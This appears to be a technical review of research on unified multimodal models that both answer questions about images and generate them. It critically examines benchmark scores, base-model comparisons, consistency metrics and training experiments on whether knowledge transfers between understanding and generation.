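Across the whole benchmark, 13 of the 17 models with a published gain from unified training scored below their base models. Six of the seven models in the table scored lower overall when they drew an image before answering. The seventh, BAGEL, gained 0.26 points, which is too small to mean much.

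Keeping the original picture available doesn't seem to prevent the drop in scores. On the attentional-focusing task, which comes from RealUnify, the seven models' average fell from 44.9 to 33.9, about the same drop as in RealUnify, where the drawing apparently replaced the original. The loss of the original picture may therefore explain less of the drop in RealUnify than it seemed to.

### Where drawing first helps

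The largest gains are in mazes and sliding puzzles. BAGEL's maze score rose from 2.1% to 28.1% and its sliding-puzzle score from 0.9% to 19.5%. There are only 100 mazes, so the fractional maze scores presumably include credit for individual moves. Wen and colleagues suggest that the drawings serve as an external workspace, so the model doesn't have to remember each position.

Here too, the gain may come from having to work one move at a time rather than from the drawings, since the mazes come from Uni-MMMU, where BAGEL drew no valid maze pictures. It is also unclear what the models had to do in the direct condition. The paper's appendix prints the same instruction to draw every move under both conditions, while Wen and colleagues show a text-only instruction on their project page.

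Other models had mixed results. Show-o2 gained about four points on each puzzle, but Ovis-U1 fell from 13.4% to 0.3% on mazes and from 33.4% to 0.7% on sliding puzzles. ILLUME+ rose from 6.93% to 12.87% on mazes. However, X-Omni, AIA and the language model LLaDA-Instruct also scored exactly 12.87% without drawing, so perhaps all four gave the same stock reply.

Models that aren't unified can also benefit from drawings made by a separate image editor. With these drawings, the vision-language model Qwen2.5-VL-7B improved from 14.1% to 25.6% on mazes and from 5.6% to 19.7% on sliding puzzles.

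Wen and colleagues also report consistent gains on multi-step spatial questions, where six of the seven models improved and the average rose from 24.0% to 30.1%. The questions have four options, so guessing gives 25%. Ovis-U1's improvement from 12% to 27% only brought it to about chance. The average fell on each of the other four spatial subtasks, and it fell from 23.9% to 23.2% across the whole spatial category.

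Results were more promising on pictures with a hidden shape, such as a logo formed by trees and rocks. Uni-Video, which leaves the parameters of Qwen2.5-VL-7B unchanged, identified 50% of the hidden logos after drawing, while Qwen2.5-VL-7B alone identified 20%. For hidden objects, the scores were 36% and 10%. Drawing an outline might well make a camouflaged shape easier to recognise, though BAGEL did not improve on these tasks.

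### Rating the drawings

To find out why drawing fails, Wen and colleagues had GPT-4o give the process two ratings from 1 to 5. Reasoning-to-visual alignment measures whether the drawing follows the instructions, looks right and is relevant. Answer-to-visual alignment measures whether the final answer fits the drawing and the question.

When a drawing doesn't help, the ratings can show whether the drawing itself was bad. GPT-4o with a separate image model got ratings of 4.69 and 4.72 on geometry, close to the maximum, but solved 27% of the problems, the same share as GPT-4o alone. On spatial questions its drawings scored 4.35, but its accuracy fell from 36% to 27%. Wen and colleagues conclude that good alignment is necessary for a gain but not sufficient.

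These results support the second half of that conclusion. The first half is harder to accept, because Show-o2's maze and sliding-puzzle scores rose even though its drawings for puzzles were rated 1.06, almost the lowest rating possible.

The second rating is also easy to read too much into. The judge isn't given the correct answer, so BAGEL could get 4.52 on geometry while solving 30% of the problems. The judge does see the original picture, and on charts BAGEL's answers were 91% correct and got 4.66, even though its drawings were poor (1.96). BAGEL probably read the values off the original chart, and the rating can't show whether it used its drawing at all.

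### Which base models are true ancestors?

The gain from unified training depends on the choice of base model. Wen and colleagues describe the pairs as strictly matched, but in many of them the understanding-only reference is a stand-in, because the unified model's actual starting point was a language model that couldn't read images. The table compares each unified model's listed starting point with its reference.

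| Model | Built from | Compared with | Gain from unified training |
|---|---|---|---|
| UAE | Qwen2.5-VL-3B | Qwen2.5-VL-3B | −1.45 |
| OmniGen2 | Qwen2.5-VL | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | −2.46 |
| OneCAT | Qwen2.5-VL | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | −3.30 |
| JavisGPT | Qwen2.5-VL | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | −3.73 |
| MammothModa2 | Qwen3-VL-8B | Qwen3-VL-8B | −7.78 |
| MMaDA | LLaDA-Instruct (text) | LLaDA-Instruct | +4.04 |
| FUDOKI | Janus (unified) | Janus | −3.96 |
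| AIA | Janus-Pro (unified) | A DeepSeek model | +2.79 |
| BAGEL | Qwen2.5 (text) | LLaVA-OneVision | +2.49 |
| Janus-Pro | DeepSeek-LLM (text) | A DeepSeek model | +1.53 |
| Ovis-U1 | Qwen3-1.7B (text) | Qwen2.5-VL-3B | −0.24 |
| X-Omni | Qwen2.5 (text) | LLaVA-OneVision | −1.72 |
| Show-o2 | Qwen2.5 (text) | LLaVA-OneVision | −1.76 |
| TokenFlow-XL | Qwen2.5 (text) | LLaVA-OneVision | −2.63 |
| MIO | Yi-6B (text) | Yi-VL-6B | −3.03 |
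| ILLUME+ | Qwen2.5 (text) | LLaVA-OneVision | −3.81 |
| Emu3 | LLaMA-2 (text) | A LLaVA model | −4.60 |

Only the first five models have a vision-language model as their listed ancestor, and each scored lower than its ancestor. None of the four gains was measured against a vision-language ancestor.

Whether unified training appears to have helped BAGEL depends on which understanding-only model it is compared with. Overall, BAGEL is 1.4 points ahead of Qwen2.5-VL-7B and 1.9 behind Qwen3-VL-8B. About half of its gain over LLaVA-OneVision comes from 100 plane-geometry problems, of which BAGEL solved 58 and LLaVA-OneVision 21. But Qwen2.5-VL-7B solved 46 of them and Qwen3-VL-8B solved 67, and neither can generate images, so BAGEL may have beaten LLaVA-OneVision because it had better mathematical training data.

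MMaDA has the largest gain, and nearly all of it comes from three subtasks that ask what type of scene a picture shows. LLaDA-Instruct scored between 7% and 9% on these, about what it would get by guessing among the 11 scenes, while MMaDA scored between 44% and 55%. MMaDA's training evidently taught it to recognise scenes, but an understanding-only model could have learned that too.

Janus-Pro's gain also depends on two subtasks that its reference, the DeepSeek model, failed. The DeepSeek model scored 1% on mental tracking, where guessing gives 25%, so most of its replies there were probably unusable. It scored 0% on the map tasks. Without these two subtasks, Janus-Pro would score slightly lower than the DeepSeek model.

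The list of base models is also uncertain. According to *TorchUMM*, OmniGen2 started from the 3B version of Qwen2.5-VL, not the 7B version that UniG2U-Bench uses as its reference. Compared with the 3B version, OmniGen2 loses 0.40 points instead of 2.46.

### How large a difference means anything?

The paper's appendix contains a useful check on the size of these differences. UniPic2, UniWorld-V1, STAR-7B and Uni-Video add image generation to Qwen2.5-VL-7B without changing its parameters. When these models answer directly, they should therefore score the same as Qwen2.5-VL-7B, 34.45, but they scored between 32.79 and 33.93.

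Wen and colleagues attribute the gaps to details such as software versions, image compression and numerical precision, and leave these direct scores out of the main results. But the same details could affect the other models. UAE's loss of 1.45 points is no larger than differences that arose without any change to the parameters. All four models also scored too low, so part of the general pattern of losses may have the same cause. Scores in single categories are even less stable. On charts, UniWorld-V1 scored 65% and Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 86%, although the two supposedly have the same parameters.

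MammothModa2's loss of 7.78 points is too large to dismiss this way, but its results look faulty. It scored exactly zero on five subtasks, which accounts for 4.8 points of the loss. One of the five is a jigsaw task with only two options, where guessing would give about 50%, so the model probably failed to reply in the required format. Its scores on six perception subtasks are also identical to those of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which isn't its listed base model. Someone may have copied the wrong figures, or the version tested may have been built on Qwen2.5-VL-7B and so was compared with the wrong model.

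Another error is that JavisGPT and TokenFlow-XL, two different models, have the same score on every subtask. Wen and colleagues repeat the duplicate rows on their project page. The paper's appendix gives different direct scores for TokenFlow-XL, with an overall score of 29.15. If those scores are correct, TokenFlow-XL's loss is 4.20 points instead of 2.63.

Wen and colleagues also report that models with the same base gain and lose on similar subtasks, and infer that what a model inherits from its base shapes how generation affects it. But the method would produce some similarity by itself, because it subtracts the same base scores from every model in a group. For example, LLaVA-OneVision did unusually well on visual tracking, so all five models compared with it appear to have lost 7 to 11 points there. The paper lists the five models' shared ancestor as Qwen2.5, a family of text models in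 several sizes, so they did not inherit anything from a common vision-language model.

### Could forgetting explain the losses?

A model can lose old abilities when it trains on something new, which is called catastrophic forgetting. Wen and colleagues say the evidence "solidly refutes" forgetting as the cause of the losses, because developers trained the unified models on large amounts of understanding data alongside the generation data. They instead blame interference between the understanding and generation objectives, and call the loss an "alignment tax".

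The argument is a reason to think severe forgetting is less likely, but it isn't a test. A model can get worse at understanding images without learning to generate them if its new understanding data is smaller, narrower or lower in quality than the data the base model learned from. To isolate interference from generation training, researchers would have to continue training the base model on the same understanding data alone. UniG2U-Bench doesn't include such a model, though some training experiments do.

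*TorchUMM* compares how unified models and the models it treats as their starting points respond to 200 visual mathematics questions reworded without changing their meaning. OmniGen2 behaved almost exactly like Qwen2.5-VL-3B, while Show-o2 differed much more from Qwen2.5-VL-7B, both in its answers and in its internal representations. *TorchUMM* concludes that unified training can overwrite useful inherited behaviour. However, Wen and colleagues list a text model, Qwen2.5-7B, as Show-o2's starting point. If they are right, the difference from Qwen2.5-VL-7B does not show that Show-o2 lost visual abilities, because it never inherited them.

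### The choice of tasks and the strongest system

Wen and colleagues chose categories where drawing could in theory help. This selection favours generate-then-answer, which makes the method's overall losses more striking. For the same reason, the gains in mazes and hidden shapes may not carry over to ordinary questions about photographs.

Some items are poorly suited to this comparison. One physics question asks where a coin dropped from the Leaning Tower of Pisa will be after a given time. A formula is enough to answer it, and the paper shows a model drawing a coin that doesn't help. The 100 solid geometry problems were so hard that nearly every model scored zero, so they can hardly reveal a gain or a loss.

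Gemini paired with Google's image model Nano Banana Pro scored highest by far, at 60.8. The pair solved 85% of the geometry problems, while BAGEL solved 30% after drawing. But the paper has no score for Gemini alone, so we can't tell how much the drawings contributed. In the other two pairs, GPT-4o fell from 38.96 alone to 35.44 when an image model drew for it, and Qwen2.5-VL-7B fell from 34.45 to 32.96.

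### The same models on other benchmarks

A unified model's apparent strengths also depend on the benchmark. *TorchUMM*, a toolkit from April 2026, runs 15 models through 12 benchmarks with standard settings. GenEval and DPG-Bench both test whether a picture matches its prompt, but Ovis-U1 came first of 15 on GenEval (90.1) and second-to-last on DPG-Bench (62.2). MMaDA scored highest on WISE and third-lowest on GenEval.

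The toolkit's WISE scores come from a different judge, Qwen2.5-VL-72B, which gave BAGEL 0.40 instead of GPT-4o's 0.52.

The toolkit paper argues that there is a trade-off between understanding and generation, mainly because Emu3.5 does well on generation benchmarks but has the lowest perception score on MME, a test of understanding. But BAGEL leads on understanding and also generates well. These models differ in size, data and design, so their rankings can't show that learning one ability reduced the other.

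Tests of further training are more informative because they compare a model with its own earlier version. The table shows BAGEL's results under five training methods. The first three benchmarks measure understanding (MathVista consists of visual mathematics problems), and the last three measure generation.

| Further training | MMMU | MM-Vet | MathVista | GenEval | DPG-Bench | WISE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
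| None | 51.9 | 65.9 | 71.6 | 78.8 | 84.1 | 0.40 |
| RecA (reconstructing images) | 52.3 | 66.1 | 51.6 | 83.1 | 85.2 | 0.42 |
| UniCoT (reasoning in text and images) | 53.1 | 64.5 | 73.0 | 77.9 | 83.5 | 0.40 |
| UniGame (self-play) | 52.4 | 60.7 | 72.2 | 85.8 | 65.8 | 0.40 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 52.6 | 61.2 | 73.1 | 78.0 | 83.0 | 0.23 |
| IRG (reasoning between drawings) | 48.0 | 40.7 | 68.0 | 72.1 | 81.8 | 0.38 |

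UniGame is the clearest example of how the choice of benchmark can decide the conclusion. It appears to improve both understanding and generation when judged only by MMMU and GenEval, but to damage both when judged by MM-Vet and DPG-Bench.

RecA comes closest to a general improvement, but its MathVista score is exactly 20 points lower than the original model's, which could be a real loss or a misprint. Two newer methods, LatentUMM and FlexUMM, raised BAGEL's scores on all three understanding tests. Both come from members of the team that built the toolkit, so an independent test would be useful.

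If a method trains understanding and generation together, a rise in both wouldn't establish transfer, because each may improve from its own examples. To show that one helped the other, researchers would have to train only one and measure both.

The toolkit's case study of three models claims that OmniGen2, the least unified of them, is the best at following instructions on UEval. That claim is based on example pictures, but in the toolkit's own results Show-o2 scored higher on UEval than OmniGen2 (29.1 versus 25.8).

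OmniGen2 did better when the researchers asked for step-by-step reasoning on MathVista. It got 58.1% right, compared with 50.0% for Show-o2 and 29.3% for MMaDA. OmniGen2 nearly always wrote out its reasoning, while the other two usually replied with only a few words. A model that no longer writes out its reasoning may have lost a useful ability in training, but the three models had different starting points, so the differences between them can't be attributed to how closely each one combines understanding and generation.

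### The argument that unification costs capability

Luo and colleagues, including several members of the same team, develop these results into a general argument in an October 2026 position paper. They describe a "Unification Paradox", in which putting several abilities into one model doesn't guarantee an overall gain and may weaken some of them. One cause they give is the familiar conflict between the information that understanding and generation each need from an image.

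They also propose a way to measure the cost. Each ability k gets a score from 0 to 1, and the researcher compares the unified model with a reference:

Δₖ = unified model's score on ability k − reference model's score on ability k

D = w₁Δ₁ + w₂Δ₂ + …

The weights w add up to 1 and represent how much each ability matters. D is the "unification dividend". Unification succeeds only if, after allowing for statistical uncertainty, D isn't negative and no essential ability has fallen by more than a tolerance fixed in advance. Clear evidence that D is negative, or that any essential ability has fallen by more than the tolerance, confirms the paradox. Any other result is inconclusive.

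Suppose generation improves by 0.10 and understanding falls by 0.04. With equal weights, the average change, D, is +0.03. If the largest allowed loss is 0.02 and the measurements are precise enough to show that understanding fell by more than that, the model still fails, because the gain in generation doesn't offset the loss in understanding.

The result depends heavily on which model the unified model is compared with. Luo and colleagues allow either a specialised model or the model as it was before unification. A vision-language model can't generate images, so adding even mediocre image generation would count as a large gain over the original model. The same images might count as a loss when compared with those of a specialised image generator. UniG2U-Bench measures only understanding, so it can show a loss in understanding but not any accompanying gain in generation.

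Luo and colleagues' evidence is weaker than their definition calls for. Their main figures come from ordinary fine-tuning of BAGEL and TokenFlow, which were already unified. The losses show that further training can damage a unified model, but it can also damage other models. They acknowledge that the results don't isolate shared structure as the cause, and they don't calculate D for any model.

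## Tests of whether knowledge is shared between answering and drawing

Comparing a unified model's scores with its base model's can't show whether the unified model uses the same knowledge to answer questions and to draw. It can score higher or lower than the base model whether the two abilities share all their knowledge or none.

Some researchers test whether knowledge is shared by asking a trained model for the same fact in words and in a picture, then checking whether the answers agree. Others teach a model something new through one ability and test it through the other. Tests of agreement are older than most of today's unified models. *Exposing and Addressing Cross-Task Inconsistency in Unified Vision-Language Models* (2023) introduced one called CocoCon and found that inconsistency between tasks was a significant problem.

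### One question, two forms of answer

*Quantifying the Gap between Understanding and Generation within Unified Multimodal Models* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) introduced GapEval, a set of 646 questions that a model can answer in words or with a picture. One question asks which animal is common in cancer research because of its genetic similarity to humans, and the matching prompt asks for an image of that animal, a mouse. Other items ask the model to swap the numbers of two kinds of object in a picture, to describe or draw a kitchen scene without its fruit knife, or to solve a reasoning problem. GPT-5-mini marks each response right or wrong.

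The answering and drawing versions of a question are not always equally hard. In the answering version of one physics question, the model has to work out what happens to the water in a U-shaped tube when wind blows over the right-hand side. The drawing prompt includes the answer, that the water rises on the right, so the model only has to illustrate it.

The table shows results for the world-knowledge questions. The "Expected if unrelated" column is the product of the two separate success rates.

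| Model | Text right | Image right | Both right | Expected if unrelated | Gap score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniWorld-V1 | 93.3 | 92.7 | 87.8 | 86.5 | 12.6 |
| Emu3.5 | 60.1 | 58.3 | 47.7 | 35.1 | 14.0 |
| OneCAT | 88.3 | 62.9 | 57.1 | 55.5 | 33.1 |
| GPT-Image-1 | 95.9 | 68.0 | 66.7 | 65.2 | 44.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Image | 94.6 | 62.6 | 59.2 | 59.2 | 51.5 |
| BAGEL | 88.2 | 58.5 | 52.2 | 51.6 | 56.7 |
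| UniPic2 | 79.6 | 41.2 | 39.3 | 32.8 | 65.2 |
| OmniGen2 | 86.2 | 35.5 | 29.9 | 30.6 | 81.6 |

Nine of the paper's eleven unified models are within two points of the expected figure, much like the models on Unison's consistency score. Emu3.5 and UniPic2 are the exceptions. Emu3.5 correctly answered 60% of all questions, but 82% of those it could also draw correctly. Shared knowledge could explain this, but so could a mixture of easy and hard questions.

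GPT-Image-1 has the smallest gap across the whole benchmark, 50.6, but according to a caption in the paper, GPT-5-mini wrote the text answers for the "GPT family" and GPT-Image-1 drew the images. If the scores were produced the same way, the best result for unity came from two separate models.

### How the gap score works

The gap score uses item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates pupils' abilities and the difficulty of questions from right and wrong answers. GapEval estimates two abilities for each model, one for text and one for images, and a difficulty for each form of answer. The probability of success depends on the difference:

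P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty))

Let d be the size of the difference between a model's two abilities. The unadjusted gap is d / (1 + d). The researchers then lower it for questions the model gets right both ways and raise it for questions it gets wrong both ways. If s and f are the shares of such questions, the published formula simplifies to:

gap score = 100 × dk / (1 + dk), where k = e^(2(f − s))

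Here are two invented models, assuming that text and images are equally difficult.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Right only in text | 24% | 24% |
| Right only in images | 6% | 6% |
| Right both ways | 60% | 10% |
| Wrong both ways | 10% | 60% |
| Difference in ability, d | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Gap score | 27 | 73 |

The two models produce inconsistent outputs equally often, and d is the same for both. Model B's gap score is much higher only because Model B gets more questions wrong, so the gap score partly measures general quality.

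In the real results, the adjustment also raised OneCAT's gap score on the counting questions. The model got 9.0% right in text and 9.75% in images, yet its gap score was 62.3. Working backwards through the formula gives a score of about 25 without the adjustment.

The value of d is uncertain too. If we add 1 to every model's text ability, to the average text ability and to the difficulty of text answers, all the predicted probabilities stay the same, but d changes. The published method doesn't rule out such a shift, so d may depend on where the fitting procedure starts.

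OneCAT has the smallest overall gap among the open models, which Wang, Chen and colleagues explain in two conflicting ways. They first suggest that OneCAT is better integrated than BAGEL, and later that its gap is small because it fails in both forms at once. The second explanation also conflicts with the formula, in which failing in both forms increases the gap.

### Is a small gap a precondition for synergy?

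The paper argues that a model must align its two abilities before they can help each other, since a generator can't use information it represents differently. As evidence, it reports a strong negative correlation between the gap score and results on *GIR-Bench* (2025). It says this correlation confirms "mathematically" that narrowing the gap is a prerequisite for real-world applications.

*GIR-Bench* includes 300 animals, plants, places and other real-world entities. In the generation test, a model draws one of them from an indirect description, and an image-recognition network measures how closely the drawing resembles reference pictures. In the understanding test, the model answers questions about those reference pictures. These tests are similar to GapEval's world-knowledge category, and a generally better model should do well on both. The gap score also includes an adjustment for general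 quality. A correlation is therefore expected whether or not alignment makes synergy possible.

This test also lacks the comparison needed to measure a gain. RealUnify includes one and covers seven of the same open models. The table lists each model's overall gap score and how much its drawing improved when it first rewrote the prompt in plain words.

| Model | Gap score | Gain in drawing on RealUnify |
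|---|---|---|
| OneCAT | 54.7 | +1.5 |
| UniWorld-V1 | 63.5 | +0.2 |
| Show-o2 | 67.8 | +1.5 |
| UniPic2 | 69.0 | +3.0 |
| BAGEL | 71.5 | +15.0 |
| Ovis-U1 | 84.1 | +8.1 |
| OmniGen2 | 89.5 | +2.2 |

The three models with the smallest gaps gained the least. Seven models on two different sets of tasks can't establish a trend, but BAGEL and Ovis-U1 show that a model can gain at inference without having a small gap. This may be because writing the answer down first helps most when a model knows something that it fails to use while drawing, and such a model tends to have a large gap.

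### Agreement fact by fact

Wang, Zekas and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, measure agreement on much smaller units, the individual facts in a scene. Their benchmark, XTC-Bench, represents each of 2,000 photographs as a scene graph, which lists the objects, their attributes and the relations between them. The graphs contain over 31,000 facts. The model answers questions about the photograph, such as the colour of a car, and separately draws a new picture from a prompt describing the whole scene. Software extracts a second scene graph from the drawing, and a language model scores each fact from 0 to 5, once for the answer and once for the drawing.

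After rescaling these scores to run from 0 to 1, let u be the score for the answer and g the score for the drawing:

agreement = average of 1 − |g − u|

accuracy-weighted agreement = average of (1 − |g − u|) × (g + u) / 2

The second measure exists because a model can agree with itself and be wrong. Suppose the car in the photograph is red.

| Answer | Drawing | u | g | Agreement | Accuracy-weighted |
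|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | Red | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Red | Blue | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Blue | Blue | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Blue | Green | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

In the last row, the model contradicts itself but still gets full marks for agreement because the formula compares the scores, not what the model said or drew.

One of the paper's main findings is that MMaDA shows "consistent hallucination", meaning that it makes matching mistakes when answering and drawing. MMaDA had the third-highest agreement, 0.630, and an accuracy-weighted score of only 0.144. But it could get the same scores by making unrelated mistakes. Its accuracy was low in both tasks (0.380 for answers and 0.265 for drawings), so agreement would be about 0.56 even if every fact were simply right or wrong and the errors were independent.

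Gemini 2.5 Flash had the highest scores, 0.706 for agreement and 0.623 for accuracy-weighted agreement. BAGEL was the best open model, with 0.675 and 0.569. In Wang, Zekas and colleagues' tables, generation and accuracy-weighted agreement have a correlation of about 0.99 across the nine models with both scores. This suggests that generation does predict accuracy-weighted agreement, contrary to their conclusion that neither generation nor understanding reliably does.

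Many of the drawing errors are missing objects. Each prompt describes about eight to ten objects, and only 14% of those described to Show-o could be matched to objects in its drawings. When both objects in a relation were present, every open model scored at least 0.84 for drawing the relation. Much of the apparent disagreement between answering and drawing may therefore come from the difficulty of fitting so many objects into one picture.

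The paper also suggests that predicting text and images token by token couples the two abilities more closely than combining token prediction with diffusion. Four models of the first type average 0.387, and three of the second average 0.319. But BAGEL, the best open model, is in the second group, and the first group includes BLIP3-o, which the paper elsewhere describes as a language model with a diffusion component.

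### Teaching through pictures and testing in words

Both benchmarks test knowledge that a model may have learned twice, once from photographs and once from text. Qiu and colleagues avoided this by teaching BAGEL 56 new objects. They gave each object an invented name, such as "brindolt", after checking that the original model did not consistently associate the name with anything. They then trained BAGEL either to draw the object from its name or to name it from a picture, and tested it on the other task.

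The table shows the results for the first group of eight objects. In the middle test, the model sees a picture but no list of names. The researchers calculate how likely the model is to continue "This is a" with each of the eight names, correct for names it gives a higher probability in general, and take the most likely one. In the last test, the model has to produce the name itself.

| BAGEL | Choose from four names | Name without options shown | Volunteer the name |
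|---|---|---|---|
| Chance | 0.250 | 0.125 | – |
| Before training | 0.254 | 0.141 | 0 |
| Trained to draw | 0.600 | 0.141 | 0 |
| Trained to predict text | 1.000 | 0.938 | 1.000 |

Learning to draw taught BAGEL a link between the name and the object, but the link was only strong enough to help it recognise the right name in a list. The other two tests did not detect this link, while the multiple-choice result alone would suggest that BAGEL had learned a good deal about naming. Across all 56 objects, the multiple-choice score still improved, though by less, from 0.243 to 0.520.

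Several controls rule out other explanations. Training BAGEL on names paired with the wrong objects reduced its multiple-choice score to zero, so the gain depended on the correct pairing and not just on extra training. Training on text alone left the score at 0.238. BAGEL's recognition of the objects' ordinary categories stayed at 0.931 after it was taught the new names.

BAGEL may have failed to name the objects partly because drawing practice never required it to write the unfamiliar word "brindolt", so this failure alone does not show a lack of understanding. A better test would ask for an ordinary word or number that the model can already write.

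Li, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Can Visual Generation Expand What Unified Multimodal Models Know?*, used 350 invented facts to test whether models can answer questions about details they learned by generating images. One training prompt asks for an image of Arvenbrock's jersey, and the picture shows the number 10, which never appears in the text. After training, the model has to answer "What number is on Arvenbrock's jersey?" without seeing a picture. The researchers also gave the models 10,000 unrelated questions and answers so that the models wouldn't fail just because the format was unfamiliar.

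| Model | Facts drawn correctly | Facts answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | – | 16.0% |
| BAGEL | 31.4% | 8.9% |
| GLM-Omni | 54.0% | 14.6% |
| SenseNova-U1 | 61.1% | 20.0% |

SenseNova-U1 drew 88% of the numbers correctly but answered none of the questions about them. Its clearest success was on relative size, where it answered 34 of 50 questions correctly, compared with about 25 expected from guessing. The paper describes the overall result as direct but uneven transfer, though SenseNova-U1 was the only model to beat guessing on average, and by just four points.

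The drawing test was also easier because the researchers took its prompts from the training set, whereas the questions were new. A model could pass the drawing test by reproducing a picture from training, without storing the number in a form it could use elsewhere.

Li, Hong and colleagues then added text questions about half of the invented entities to the training data. On questions about the other half, average accuracy rose for BAGEL and SenseNova-U1 but fell for GLM-Omni, and no model could answer any question about numbers or written text. Training on responses that each combined a drawing, an observation about it and an answer helped more. Some of the improvement may come from learning which answers are possible, especially for BAGEL, which started below chance.

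### Teaching in words and testing with pictures

More knowledge crossed in the other direction in Qiu and colleagues' experiment. After BAGEL had learned only to name the 56 objects, an image-recognition network matched 36.0% of its drawings to the correct object out of 24, compared with 3.9% before training. Direct training in drawing gave 65.3%. The researchers express transfer as a share of the improvement from direct training:

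transfer rate = (score after teaching the other ability − original score) / (score after direct teaching − original score)

With the multiple-choice test, the rate was 0.54 from naming to drawing and 0.36 from drawing to naming. The difference was too uncertain to show that one direction is stronger. But with a test of unaided naming, the rate from drawing to naming would have been zero.

Drawing scores also depended on which parameters stored the new name. When the researchers changed only BAGEL's shared attention parameters, which control how information passes between tokens, the model named objects almost perfectly (0.984) but could hardly draw them (0.078). When they changed another part of the shared network instead, it scored about the same on naming (0.991) but higher on drawing (0.339). A near-perfect score in the ability a model was taught therefore doesn't show whether the model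 can use that knowledge in the other.

The experiment also illustrates the weakness of GapEval's argument from correlation. Across 36 versions of the training, more knowledge transferred when the internal representation of an object's name was closer to that of its picture (a rank correlation of 0.68). But alignment helped only when enough of the shared computation came after it. Training the representations to match at the end of the network made the match perfect but lowered the drawing score from 0.562 to 0.492. Training them to match halfway through the network, without any drawing practice, gave a drawing score of 0.808 across the 56 objects.

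Wang, Chen and colleagues found less transfer when they tried to overwrite existing knowledge, such as by swapping the names of a microwave and a rice cooker. Training one ability changed that ability but barely affected the other. For BAGEL, they had to mix in its standard training data because training only one ability destroyed the other. That data may have reinforced the old names and so hidden some transfer.

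*Does Understanding Inform Generation in Unified Multimodal Models?* describes UniSandbox, which tests whether models apply facts and reasoning from text when they generate images. For the factual test, the researchers trained each model on written profiles of invented people, such as Kaelorix, a blond boy who likes strawberries and sunflowers. The model BAGEL succeeded 10% of the time when asked to draw such a person's favourite fruit or another detail from the profile, and 63% of the time when it reasoned in writing first.

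In the reverse task, the model is given a description and must draw a portrait of the person it fits. Written reasoning raised BAGEL's score only from 0% to 15%. Language models that learn "A is B" often can't recall that "B is A" even in text, so the low scores may not come from a failure to connect words with pictures.

The reasoning tests include 300 prompts such as one asking the model to draw 3 − 2 erasers. Another 600 use arbitrary rules. For example, if A stands for 1 and 1 stands for a cat, the model should draw a cat when asked for the animal that A represents. These prompts come in pairs with different answers, and a model must get both right, so one that always draws a cat scores zero. Across all the reasoning tasks, BAGEL averaged 2.8% when it drew directly and 50.8% when it wrote out its reasoning.

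The inference gain is large, and the model is unlikely to have memorised suitable pictures because the rules are made up. The gain shows that a written answer can guide BAGEL's drawing, but it doesn't show that answering and drawing share the same knowledge. If they shared it fully, writing "strawberries" first should matter much less.

The researchers also tried to train BAGEL to draw correctly without writing out its reasoning first. BAGEL made pictures using written reasoning, kept those it judged correct, and was then trained on the prompts and pictures without the reasoning. Its score without written reasoning rose from 7% to 29% on one-step sums and from 0% to 69% on the simplest rules. Training directly on longer chains of rules failed, and the model learned to draw the same one of the two possible objects every time, which is right half the time for single prompts. Starting with short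 chains and gradually adding longer ones raised the score on the longest chains to 27%.

### Visual details that answers don't use

One part of a model can also hold useful information that another part does not use. *What Generation Knows* looks for such information in the representations that six unified models use to generate images. It uses 2,084 pairs of pictures that differ in one small respect, such as an object's colour or position, to measure how strongly each model's generation-side and understanding-side representations respond to the change.

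Generation-side representations might be more sensitive only because they preserve pixels. To control for this, the researchers made another edit in the same region that changed the pixels by the same amount overall, and subtracted the response to it. The generation side was still more sensitive in all 24 combinations of model and type of change. Shuffling blocks of the image reduced this advantage every time, which suggests that much of it comes from encoding where details are.

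They then gave the text-processing layers of three models access to this information and trained them further. In all 15 comparisons across five tests of understanding, these models scored higher than versions trained on the same questions without that access. The average improvement was 6.0 points for BAGEL, 3.6 for Janus-Pro and 3.9 for Lance.

This is good evidence that a model's generation side can contain details that its answers don't normally use, but weaker evidence that learning to draw improves understanding. Many unified models have a separate image encoder for generation, so the gain may come from a second, more detailed view of the picture. The new versions also had extra parameters, and the researchers trained the added encoder on a million more images. To isolate the effect of learning to generate images, they would need to add an equally large and detailed encoder from a system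 that had never learned to do so.

### Gain without agreement, and agreement without gain

GapEval's results show why a model can gain from writing the answer before drawing even when its answers and drawings often disagree. BAGEL answered 88.2% of the world-knowledge questions correctly in text and 52.2% correctly in both text and images, so it could answer but not draw the remaining 36.0%. If BAGEL wrote the answer first, its drawing accuracy could rise by up to 36 percentage points. The gain would be smaller in practice because some of those pictures would be hard to draw even with the answer written out.

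Conversely, there were only 6.3% of items that BAGEL could draw correctly but not answer, so its drawings could add little to its factual answers. This may help explain why writing first improves drawings more often than drawing first improves answers, although a drawing can also help in other ways, such as by recording positions in a maze.

UniWorld-V1's written answers and drawings agreed far more often on these questions. It got 87.8% right in both forms, and only 5.5% right in text but not in drawing. Writing the answer first could hardly improve its drawings, because they already showed nearly everything it could answer correctly in text. If a model can express exactly the same facts in both forms, there are no facts to transfer between them.

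High agreement between a model's answers and drawings doesn't rule out an earlier training gain, since learning to draw may have helped UniWorld-V1 learn the facts. Practice in drawing could also improve a model's perception without teaching it which animal is common in cancer research, producing a training gain without much agreement. To test for a training gain, researchers have to change what a model learns and compare the results.

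## Training experiments that measure transfer directly

Comparing finished models can't isolate the effect of training on both understanding and generation, because the models differ in too many other ways. Several research groups have therefore trained their own models, one copy on a single ability and another on both. Wu and colleagues ran one of the most thorough of these experiments.

Wu and colleagues start all of their copies from Qwen3-1.7B, a small language model that can't process images. Most unified models use a pretrained image encoder, but these don't. They take in and produce pixels, so whatever they learn about images comes from the experiment itself.

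The understanding-only copy trained on about 78 million examples and the generation-only copy on about 185 million. The joint copy trained on both full sets, so it had as much training in each ability as the copy trained only on that ability, but more training overall.

### Three ways to share parameters

Wu and colleagues tried three designs:

- With full sharing, the language model's own parameters process everything: text, the images the model reads and the images it generates.
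- With a separate visual branch, the language model's parameters process only text. A second set of parameters, trained from scratch, processes all images.
- With a task split, the language model's parameters process text and the images the model reads, while the second set processes only the images it is generating. BAGEL divides the work in much the same way.

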